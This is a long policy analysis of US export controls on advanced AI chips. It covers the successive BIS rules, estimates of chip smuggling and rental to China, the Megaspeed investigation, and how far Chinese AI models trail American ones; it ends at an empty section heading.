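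Huang still holds his old view, though he now puts it more cautiously. In remarks for House members on 1 December, he wrote that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build its own industry. Two days later, in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argued that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and that America should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. He added that the government sets policy and Nvidia must comply. He did not mention the H200 or ask for sales to China.

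Huang also stopped claiming that no chips were being diverted, which had made the sales easier to defend. He told the senators that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. For years he had expressed certainty that nobody was diverting the chips to China and that China was not using American chips to train its weapons, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). A policy of selling only limited chips to acceptable customers requires knowing where the chips go, although his change of view does not refute the dependence argument.

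In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, says that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", and makes no exception for licensed sales. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accuses Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asks why the government let him.

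The administration has not settled on one position. The January rule remains in force, and during the hearing Trump posted that Huang should be free to carry on if investigators find nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). But Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states the aims of promoting American technology worldwide and keeping sensitive parts of it from misuse. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, although the Commerce Department normally handles export controls. Commerce Secretary Lutnick is due before the committee on 17 December,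 and Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that senators have authorised a subpoena in case he does not come.

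## Whether the rules restrain how AI is built or only who builds it

Huang and Amodei disagree about whether China should have American chips. Washington could side with either of them and still let any developer with enough chips train whatever it liked. The text of the rules is evidence of whether they also restrain how AI is built, because BIS explains each rule and lists what a license applicant must prove. If BIS wanted developers to build AI more carefully, some of those requirements should concern the models.

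### Four rules compared

BIS's reasons for the controls have shifted over four years. According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the first controls, in October 2022, aimed to stop certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing their own advanced AI and weapons modelling. BIS also expected those services to use AI to monitor citizens without regard for human rights.

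The January 2026 rule on the H200 cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, its conditions should keep the buyer's country from overtaking American computing capabilities or supply. The November 2026 rule aims to hinder companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries in training advanced models, which BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) links to weapons development, cyberattacks and disinformation. (That text calls AI "Super Intelligence" because a presidential order changed the official term.)

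| Rule | Stated reason | Who is limited | What an applicant must show | Condition on the safety of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Keep advanced computing from China's military and security services | Buyers in China and some listed organisations | Who will use the goods, and for what | None |
| January 2025 (AI Diffusion Rule) | Keep frontier models from hostile users, gain time for safety measures, preserve American leadership | Buyers in most countries; American companies' data centres and model weights abroad | Secure buildings, networks and staff; acceptable owners and uses | None |
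| January 2026 (H200) | Preserve technological superiority | Buyers in China and Macau | American customers come first; screened users; tested chips | None |
| November 2026 | Stop companies from hostile countries training advanced models on rented chips | Data centres that serve those companies; buyers in five more countries | Who owns the customer and who uses the computing power | None |

The rules take some account of how people use AI. All four try to keep chips from military users, and the November rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies as less dangerous. But none of the rules treats a Chinese developer of general-purpose models more favorably if it tests those models more thoroughly.

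### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips out of China. The new rule also addressed very large clusters anywhere in the world, because a cluster in a friendly country could train a model that thieves might steal or a hostile customer might rent. It therefore required a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country, but eased that requirement depending on where the buyer was based.

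The top tier contained the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. Nothing changed for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country, including Poland, India and Brazil, fell into a middle tier.

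A buyer in the middle tier could get chips in several ways, each with a limit on the chips' combined TPP. Dividing each limit by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives the approximate number of H100s it allowed.

| Route for a middle-tier buyer | Limit (TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, total for 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
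| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved company, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The last two rows describe a "validated end user", a company BIS had vetted in advance. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that such a company's chips did not count against its country's allowance, so other local buyers gained when it won approval. BIS set the company allowances to stay about 12 months behind the cluster it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models, so a middle-tier company could grow eightfold in three years without catching up.

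The rule also limited American companies, but only in where they could build. A company from the top tier could get one approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, provided it put no more than a quarter of its computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. Because these limits were percentages, a company that doubled its computing power at home could also double it abroad.

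The other new control covered the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, including models trained abroad on chips under US jurisdiction. Sending the weights outside the top tier faced a presumption of denial, except when a top-tier company stored them in its own secure facilities in a country not under embargo. BIS reasoned that someone who holds the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping to make weapons.

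The control did not apply to models whose weights were published. An American laboratory would have needed a licence to send a frontier model to a customer in Brazil, but it could have posted the same model online, where anyone, including the Chinese military, could download it. BIS argued that no published model was then known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that open models helped small companies and safety researchers. It also exempted any unpublished model weaker than the best published one, because there would be little reason to steal it. More American models would therefore have become exempt each time anyone, in China or elsewhere, published a model stronger than the previous best.

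### Security as the price of access

To win and keep approval, a company had to meet a long list of security conditions. An accredited assessor had to check its data centres every year against a demanding federal standard. Server rooms could have no windows, and guards had to patrol around the clock unless an alarm system could bring responders within 15 minutes. The company had to vet its staff, turn away anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, and account for its chips twice a year. If it stored frontier models, it also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection a thief might use to steal the models. It was responsible for ensuring that its chips were not used for censorship or unlawful surveillance. A company from a middle-tier country also needed its government to have an arrangement with the US government.

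This rule came closer than any other American chip rule to making access depend on conduct. A company in Brazil could have gone from 1,700 H100s a year to a total of 320,000 by securing its data centres, chips and models well. But BIS did not require the company to test a model for dangerous abilities, assess the risks of a training run or stop if something went wrong. BIS observed that leading developers typically build safeguards into their models, but did not make those safeguards a condition of access.

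Even perfect security would not by itself have let the Brazilian company train at the frontier. An approved company needed separate permission from BIS to train a model covered by the weights control in a country outside the top tier, or to rent computing power to a company from such a country to train one. The Brazilian company could qualify for the chips through its conduct, but whether it could use them for frontier training still depended on its nationality and location.

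In the same paragraph of the rule, BIS left approved companies free to sell access to finished models, and to rent out computing power for running them, unless the United States placed equivalent restrictions on domestic computers. BIS made no such promise about training.

Security does contribute to safety, since a developer cannot fix or withdraw a stolen model. BIS also gave a broader safety reason for the rule: to allow "the development of safety mitigations before the most advanced model weights" and largest clusters spread around the world. This reasoning has the same gap as Amodei's later, fuller version of the argument, because nothing in the rule required leading developers to use the time for safety work.

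### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, tell its officials not to enforce it in the meantime and issue a replacement later, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. According to the research company Kharon, BIS called the requirements "burdensome". American companies and allied governments had also protested.

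The replacement did not appear for a year and a half. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it 15 days later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The old rule remained in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to weigh for themselves the risk of ignoring it.

The suspension even cast doubt on an older control, the 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in China. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different section of the regulations, and exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing it too. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026).

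In November 2026 BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, its allowances and its control on model weights. Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so the United States still claimed jurisdiction over those chips everywhere. But it gave up the scheme that would have rewarded secure buyers in middle-tier countries with a growing supply. The repeal was a relief to most of those countries, which could again buy chips without a licence. It changed little for Chinese companies, because the Diffusion Rule had never offered them a way to qualify.

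American developers still face no binding federal limit on what they may train. The reporting requirement for large training runs is no longer in force, the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and the state laws in California and New York mostly require disclosure.

### Where a refused chip goes

Even if the rules set no conditions on safe development and do not limit training in the United States, they might restrain AI by reducing the total computing power available to train it. Whether they do depends largely on the chip factories.

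Suppose chipmakers can make 10 million advanced chips a year and buyers want more than that. If China had been buying 2 million, an embargo raises everyone else's supply from 8 million to 10 million, and the world can train as many large models as before. An embargo lowers the total number of chips sold only if chipmakers cannot find other buyers for the chips China would have bought.

The January 2026 rule suggests that BIS expects other buyers to want the chips China is refused, since conditions protecting American orders and factory capacity would be pointless if there were chips to spare. While the shortage lasts, refusing a sale to China mostly moves computing power to the United States and its partners. Once supply catches up with demand, refusing a sale would reduce chip production, although any chips China made for itself in response would partly offset the reduction.

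Redistribution could still make AI safer if it moved chips from careless developers to careful ones. BIS, however, sorts buyers by how hostile their governments are and how likely their chips are to be diverted. Those criteria are sensible for an agency worried about foreign armies, but they are a poor guide to how carefully a laboratory tests its models.

### Fewer developers

The best defence of the controls is that having fewer frontier developers is safer, even if total computing power stays the same. Suppose each developer has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. With ten developers, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. With five, it is about 10 per cent.

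A small group of developers is also easier to regulate, particularly if they are all in one country. Congress could bind every American developer with a single law, but it has no authority over a laboratory in Hangzhou. The Diffusion Rule would have made such a law somewhat harder to escape, because an approved company would have needed permission from BIS to move its frontier training outside the top tier. The company could still have trained in Japan or any other top-tier country, whatever the rules there. Under Belfield's plan, those countries would also have to meet common safety standards.

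All of this assumes that concentration does not make the remaining developers more dangerous. If the extra chips speed up those five companies enough to raise each one's annual risk to 4 per cent, the chance of a disaster is back above 18 per cent. Regulating a small group also requires a willing government, and the federal government has mostly moved away from regulation since January 2025. The defence is therefore strongest as an argument for combining controls with domestic law.

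Defenders can also fairly object to judging the controls only by their text, since a measure's effects need not match its stated aim. A rule that BIS wrote to hold back the Chinese military may, by leaving a developer short of chips, delay a dangerous model just as effectively as a rule written for safety.

The aim of an export control affects how long it lasts and how officials use their discretion. An agency that wanted to limit the number of frontier developers would be reluctant to approve large sales of H200s to China at any price, while one that wanted American superiority could approve them as long as American companies had more chips. The January 2026 rule follows the second approach. It increases the number of companies that could carry out large training runs, without requiring any of them to develop AI carefully.

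BIS already requires an independent laboratory to test the chips before they go to China. With few new procedures, it could require similar tests of the models that large buyers train on them. It would be harder to persuade a Chinese company to accept such tests while American companies with far more chips faced no such requirement.

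## Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

BIS can set conditions only for companies that need its permission and ask for it. Chinese developers have also obtained American computing power from smugglers, who do not ask for permission, and from data-centre companies abroad, which did not need it until November 2026.

The law treats diversion, remote access and licensed sales differently, though news reports often lump them together as chips "reaching China". Diversion is illegal. Remote access means using chips in a data centre elsewhere, usually by renting them over the internet. It was generally lawful for Chinese companies until 19 November 2026 and still is in small amounts. Licensed sales, such as those of the H200, are lawful as long as the buyer and seller keep to the licence. A company in Shenzhen could therefore have used an H100 in Malaysia for years without anyone breaking a rule,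 while sending the same chip to Shenzhen without a licence would have been a crime.

Smuggled chips also make it harder to restrain AI development than rented or licensed chips do. The US government has some leverage over rented and licensed chips, but it cannot cut off someone using smuggled ones, and inspectors from a future AI agency would not know where to find them.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

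Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found diversion to be small, but there was little evidence either way at the time. Later estimates are much higher, though they use different methods and count different things.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, released an estimate of chip smuggling to China in June 2025. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist argue that smuggling was to be expected because China has a long history of evading American export restrictions, the authorities have rarely punished it, and Nvidia's chips are faster, more plentiful and easier to program than anything Chinese companies could buy legally. Grunewald and Fist combined public evidence with a probabilistic model, which takes a range of plausible values for each unknown and calculates a range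 of totals. Their range for 2024 was wide, mainly because so little was known. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives it as between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000.

The research group Epoch AI covered a longer period. It estimated in April 2026 that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China through 2025, according to the summary in its *Geopolitics of AI*. A chip with twice the performance of an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of all the computing power in China. If that is right, smuggling was one of China's main sources of computing power.

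Epoch AI used a database of specific allegations about diverted or missing chips. It also estimated the size of the resale market from press investigations into how many vendors there were and how much they sold. That estimate uses parts of Grunewald and Fist's work, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI warns that the true total could be lower or higher, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and smugglers presumably also moved chips that nobody reported.

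C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted only what it could find in documents. It identified 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At $25,000 each, the 660,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would be worth $16.5 billion, about a thousand times as much as C4ADS found. The two results are compatible because smugglers rarely name banned chips in public documents, but the gap shows that any large estimate depends heavily on inference.

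The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is roughly 750,000 chips.

SemiAnalysis's total is hard to compare with Epoch AI's estimate because it is given in power, and the computing capacity it implies depends on which chips are used. A recent chip such as the B300 needs about two kilowatts, so the total would be enough for 750,000 B300s, equal to some 2.7 million H100s by TPP. An H100 needs closer to 1.4 kilowatts, so the same power would run about 1.1 million H100s. Only the lower number falls within Epoch AI's range, although SemiAnalysis's total also covers most of another year. SemiAnalysis also relies partly on private sources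 that outsiders cannot check.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Smuggled chips, from a probabilistic model | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; median about 140,000 |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled computing power, from allegations and resale reports | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents; median 660,000 |
| Epoch AI | Specific allegations only | Through 2025 | Almost 300,000 H100-equivalents |
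| C4ADS | Chips that public records name | 2023 to January 2026 | About $15 million worth |
| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted chips now in China, by power | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts, or some 750,000 chips |

### What trade statistics can and cannot show

SemiAnalysis's public evidence comes from customs records. According to Nanos and colleagues, the value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China.

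They also give an innocent reason for much of the gap. China records imports by the country where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to. Suppose a Taiwanese factory sends a $400,000 server to Malaysia, and a dealer there sells it to a company in Shanghai. Taiwan's statistics will show an export to Malaysia and China's will show an import from Taiwan, and both will be correct. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which Chinese companies may buy freely. The gap therefore shows that servers travel through third countries, but not that anyone smuggled them.

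Nanos and his colleagues calculate that the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, after a sharp rise in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these machines probably contained AI chips. The researchers found at least $11 billion of suspect trade in public statistics for 2026. At $35,000 a chip, that would be about 310,000 chips in less than a year.

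The price is much better evidence than the 75-fold gap, but it doesn't show which chips a server contains. China can legally buy some expensive AI servers, including those with licensed H200s. Licensed H200s don't explain shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia well, however, because the January 2026 rule eased licensing only for H200s that come from the United States. Nanos and colleagues think the United States itself is the largest source of re-exported chips, which would make a focus on South-East Asia somewhat misleading.

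Epoch AI found another mismatch in the trade data for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 90,000 chips at the same price. This gap could also have innocent causes. A Malaysian server might travel through Singapore, for example, or pass through a free-trade zone whose traffic Malaysia leaves out of its exports. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January, but these normally cause only small differences, and China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. Epoch AI calls the pattern "consistent with" smuggling, which is about as much as such data can establish.

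### Prosecutions

Criminal cases give more detail about individual shipments, but they are weak evidence of the total smuggled, because the number of cases depends on how hard the authorities look. The Department of Justice (2026) reports that under the Trump administration prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars.

Fortune (2026) describes one of the American cases, in which a New York marketing executive allegedly texted a business partner in March 2024 about finding people to help move banned Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. He allegedly called the business "lucrative". If the profits run to millions of dollars, as the message suggested, occasional prosecutions may not deter many people.

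Authorities can quickly lose track of exported chips, as a case in Singapore shows. Singapore opened a fraud investigation into servers that had gone from there to Malaysia and probably contained Nvidia chips. According to Fortune (2025), a minister said that officials did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia, and that Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States for help. The Information has since reported new charges in Singapore and a raid on a Taiwan office of the server maker Supermicro. The United States had earlier charged people with links to Supermicro.

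### Megaspeed

The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and so far it has produced no public charges.

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Thairath Online cites. That was about 136,000 chips, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia totaled $12 billion.

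The imports did not themselves break American law, so investigators have to establish whether the chips stayed where Megaspeed said they would and who owns the company. Ownership matters because exporters have needed a licence since October 2023 to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent. C4ADS describes a network of owners who may have ties to China, while Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed has such ties, according to Tom's Hardware. If Megaspeed is independent of China and kept its chips in South-East Asia, it could probably have rented them all to Chinese companies legally.

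According to a letter that Senator Cotton's office released in October 2025, officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. That would be odd for a company whose business is renting out chips. It could mean that the company planned to resell them, or that a data centre was late in opening.

The US government has confirmed only an outline of the case. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

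Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, passes on a *New York Times* report alleging that Nvidia interfered with the investigation. The fuller chronology in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) does not establish that the lawyer caused the halt, though Stanciuc's headline suggests it. According to unnamed officials, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators in August 2025 and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had permitted the contact. The investigators declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work because the Justice Department asked it to.

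House Democrats gave Commerce Secretary Lutnick until 1 December to hand over records about the Megaspeed case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). As of 10 November, Commerce had not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026).

### Why renting was legal

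For most of the controls' history, Chinese companies that could make do with remote access to chips had little need to smuggle them. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an opinion that BIS gave in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. BIS concluded that its export regulations didn't cover selling computing power over a network, because a customer who rents a chip receives only the results of calculations, and no goods or technology are sent abroad.

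A developer who rents 30,000 chips can finish the same training run as one who owns them, and can then download the weights. The October 2023 rule applied to Chinese companies abroad only when they bought chips, so a Chinese developer could still rent them from a Malaysian company.

The rental market is also far larger than the smuggling trade. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that American designers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and 2025, of which some 9 million are available to rent. If Chinese companies rented 5 per cent of those, to take an illustrative figure, they would have 450,000, about two-thirds of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips.

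### The rule of 19 November 2026

Under the new rule, anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule controls the shipment of the chips rather than declaring that renting them out is an export.

Morrison Foerster explains that computing power counts as significant above a total of 12,000,000 TPP. This threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data among themselves to work as a whole. If the rule didn't cover linked data centres, an operator could split one large cluster among several buildings and treat each as a separate data centre.

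The rule also covers data centres that change their customers. If a Malaysian company buys chips for local use and later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Putting the chips into a foreign-made machine does not remove this requirement. American export law normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster note that this exemption does not apply here.

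Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the deadline is 17 February 2027, and qualifying shipments already on their way could continue until 21 December. Operators who miss the deadline but carry on face "future export restrictions", which might cut off a growing company's supply of new chips while leaving its old ones running. Morrison Foerster consider BIS's claims about the legality of some earlier rentals contestable. Those claims could matter a great deal to operators who relied on the 2009 opinion.

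BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can still approve a large rental. This is milder than the presumption of denial for shipping a B300 to China itself.

Shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence no matter who will use them, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. BIS has a security reason for the distinction, since it can investigate an American parent more easily, but the rule also gives American companies an advantage regardless of how carefully either company checks its customers.

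### What fits under the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out as

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s.

Each H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 760 of them running for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would perform

760 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

In 90 days, a developer who stayed within the limit at one data centre could complete about a fortieth of a 10²⁶-operation training run. The full run would take more than ten years, and finishing it in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s. Newer chips do not change the result much, because the limit is on total processing performance (TPP). A B300 has a TPP of about 56,000, so the developer could rent only about 214 of them. Training with 8-bit numbers would help more, since an H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second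 as 16-bit ones, but the 90-day total would still be only about a twentieth of 10²⁶.

So the threshold is low enough to prevent frontier training at any one site, but it still allows useful work. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, its December 2024 model, and 760 chips could supply those hours in about five months. A cluster of this size could also fine-tune existing models or run a finished one for many customers.

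### What the rule leaves open

A Chinese company could rent smaller amounts of computing power from many unconnected data centres. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would need more than 40 of them, and spreading it over that many sites is slow because the chips must constantly exchange results. If the customer connected the sites itself, BIS might argue that they had become linked. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method for adding up an operator's sites to be key subjects of public comment, which is open until 19 January 2027.

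The exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies is harder to police, because a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model. EconoTimes reports that operators must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions to use the exemption, but an operator may see only that its customer is using the chips, not what for.

The rules leave a gap inside the United States, where, as Nanos and colleagues point out, a Chinese company may legally build a data centre and use it from abroad. The new rule covers overseas data centres, and a chip that stays in America has not been exported. A Chinese developer therefore needs a licensed landlord to use 1,000 H100s in Malaysia but may be able to use 10,000 in Texas. In a letter of 12 November, senators urged the Commerce Department to deal with the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

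Texas is a better place for the chips, though, if the goal is restraint. American courts and inspectors have authority over the building, and Congress could require whoever runs it to report large training runs or test new models. No federal law currently requires this of anyone.

The Remote Access Security Act would address the problem more directly by letting BIS control remote use. Congress has not enacted the bill, which Nanos and colleagues listed among pending measures on 4 December. Until it passes, BIS has to control remote use through a rule that applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands.

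### Who will enforce it

Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but they cannot tell from outside a data centre who is using the chips inside. The rule therefore depends on exporters and operators to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. These companies have a commercial reason not to look too closely, since they may lose a sale each time they identify a doubtful customer. BIS defines "knowledge" broadly enough that ignoring warning signs is no defence, but someone still has to find those signs afterwards.

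The pace of the Megaspeed case is not encouraging. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, agents did not visit until June 2025, and almost eighteen months after the visit there were no public charges. Public Trust Tracker reports that Singapore, whose police helped with the visit, says it asked Washington for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance". BIS now has until February to examine licence applications from companies that already rent chips to Chinese companies, and it must also examine shipments to five more countries.

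The government can fairly answer that it has become tougher. The Department of Justice says Commerce's financial penalties in export-control cases are eighteen times what they were under the Biden administration. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose standing in the American control system. These threats might make up for a shortage of investigators, but only if BIS can find out where evasion is happening.

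*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests making more of the chip trade visible. The government would certify distributors and require approved shipping companies, which would use digital records and report to BIS. This would make it harder for chips to disappear on the way to a data centre, but it would not help BIS discover who rents them once they arrive.

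President Trump has described a different policy from the one BIS wrote. On 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, he told reporters that "we're not allowing data centers to go into other countries". According to EconoTimes, he promised "tremendous penalties" but gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials.

### The first effects on the market

Companies began to pull back before the rule appeared. Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia's cloud partners abroad faced a quota requiring 51 per cent of their business to be non-Chinese. The quota would have let a large data centre rent tens of thousands of chips to Chinese developers, so BIS's limit is far stricter.

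Since then, Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the new list. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver existing orders. Nanos and colleagues report that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled.

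These reports cover barely two weeks, and some of the business may return if BIS grants licences. Other customers will also soon put the chips to use if they are as short of them as BIS assumes in its rules. The early losses are therefore evidence that Chinese companies are losing access to computing power, but not that less of it is available for training worldwide.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and run the finished ones abroad. That would help them stay under the new threshold, because a company can split its users among many small data centres much more easily than it can split a training run. It would also make every advanced chip inside China more valuable. Even before the rule, the black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million, and a further rise would give smugglers more incentive.

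## How far the controls have held back Chinese AI

Smugglers and foreign data centres have given Chinese developers much more American computing power than BIS meant them to have, though far less than their American competitors use. If the controls restrain AI development, this shortage should make Chinese models less capable. So far, it shows more clearly in the number of chips available to Chinese developers than in what their models can do.

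### Shares of the world's computing power

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, mainly from customs records, that since 2022 the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 per cent, including the chips it makes itself. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned an even smaller share, just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that share had been falling.

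Smuggled chips might explain much of the difference. Stanford HAI (2026) estimates the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so a difference of five percentage points would be about 855,000. The median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000. Neither share counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as China's, and data on China are poor. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the known Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

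The largest Chinese sites are also much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Horinger equipment draws 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about 50 per cent more than an actual H100 needs.

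### The gap between the best models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and by between four and 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Zvi Mowshowitz judges in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July, was probably six months behind and at least four. Apart from the 14-month extreme, these gaps are all shorter than the one-to-two-year lead that would allow the slowdown Amodei wants.

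The United States and China look almost level on other measures. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March, and Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at about 3 per cent in the autumn.

The Stanford percentage is easy to misread because it compares Elo ratings, which have no natural zero. The ratings come from a public ranking in which people choose between two models' answers, and they work like chess ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage without changing anyone's preferences. If the top rating is about 1,500, a 2.7 per cent gap is 40 points, which means people prefer the leading model about 56 per cent of the time. That is close, but people mostly ask chatbots ordinary questions, which do little to separate the strongest models. The gap on this ranking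 was also smaller in February 2025, at 1.7 per cent.

Harder tests show larger gaps between the models. Kimi K3 scored just behind the top two American models on a popular index of general ability (Counterpoint Research, 2026). But a joint assessment by British and American government testers found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks such as developing exploits (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

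Two analysts using the same test can still disagree about how many months Chinese models are behind, because companies release models at irregular intervals. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in July, after American models scored 148 in January and 153 in March. The Chinese model is six months behind if measured from the January model, which it narrowly beat, and four months behind if measured from the March model, which it has yet to match. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trends fitted to each country's scores.

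### Why the effects come late

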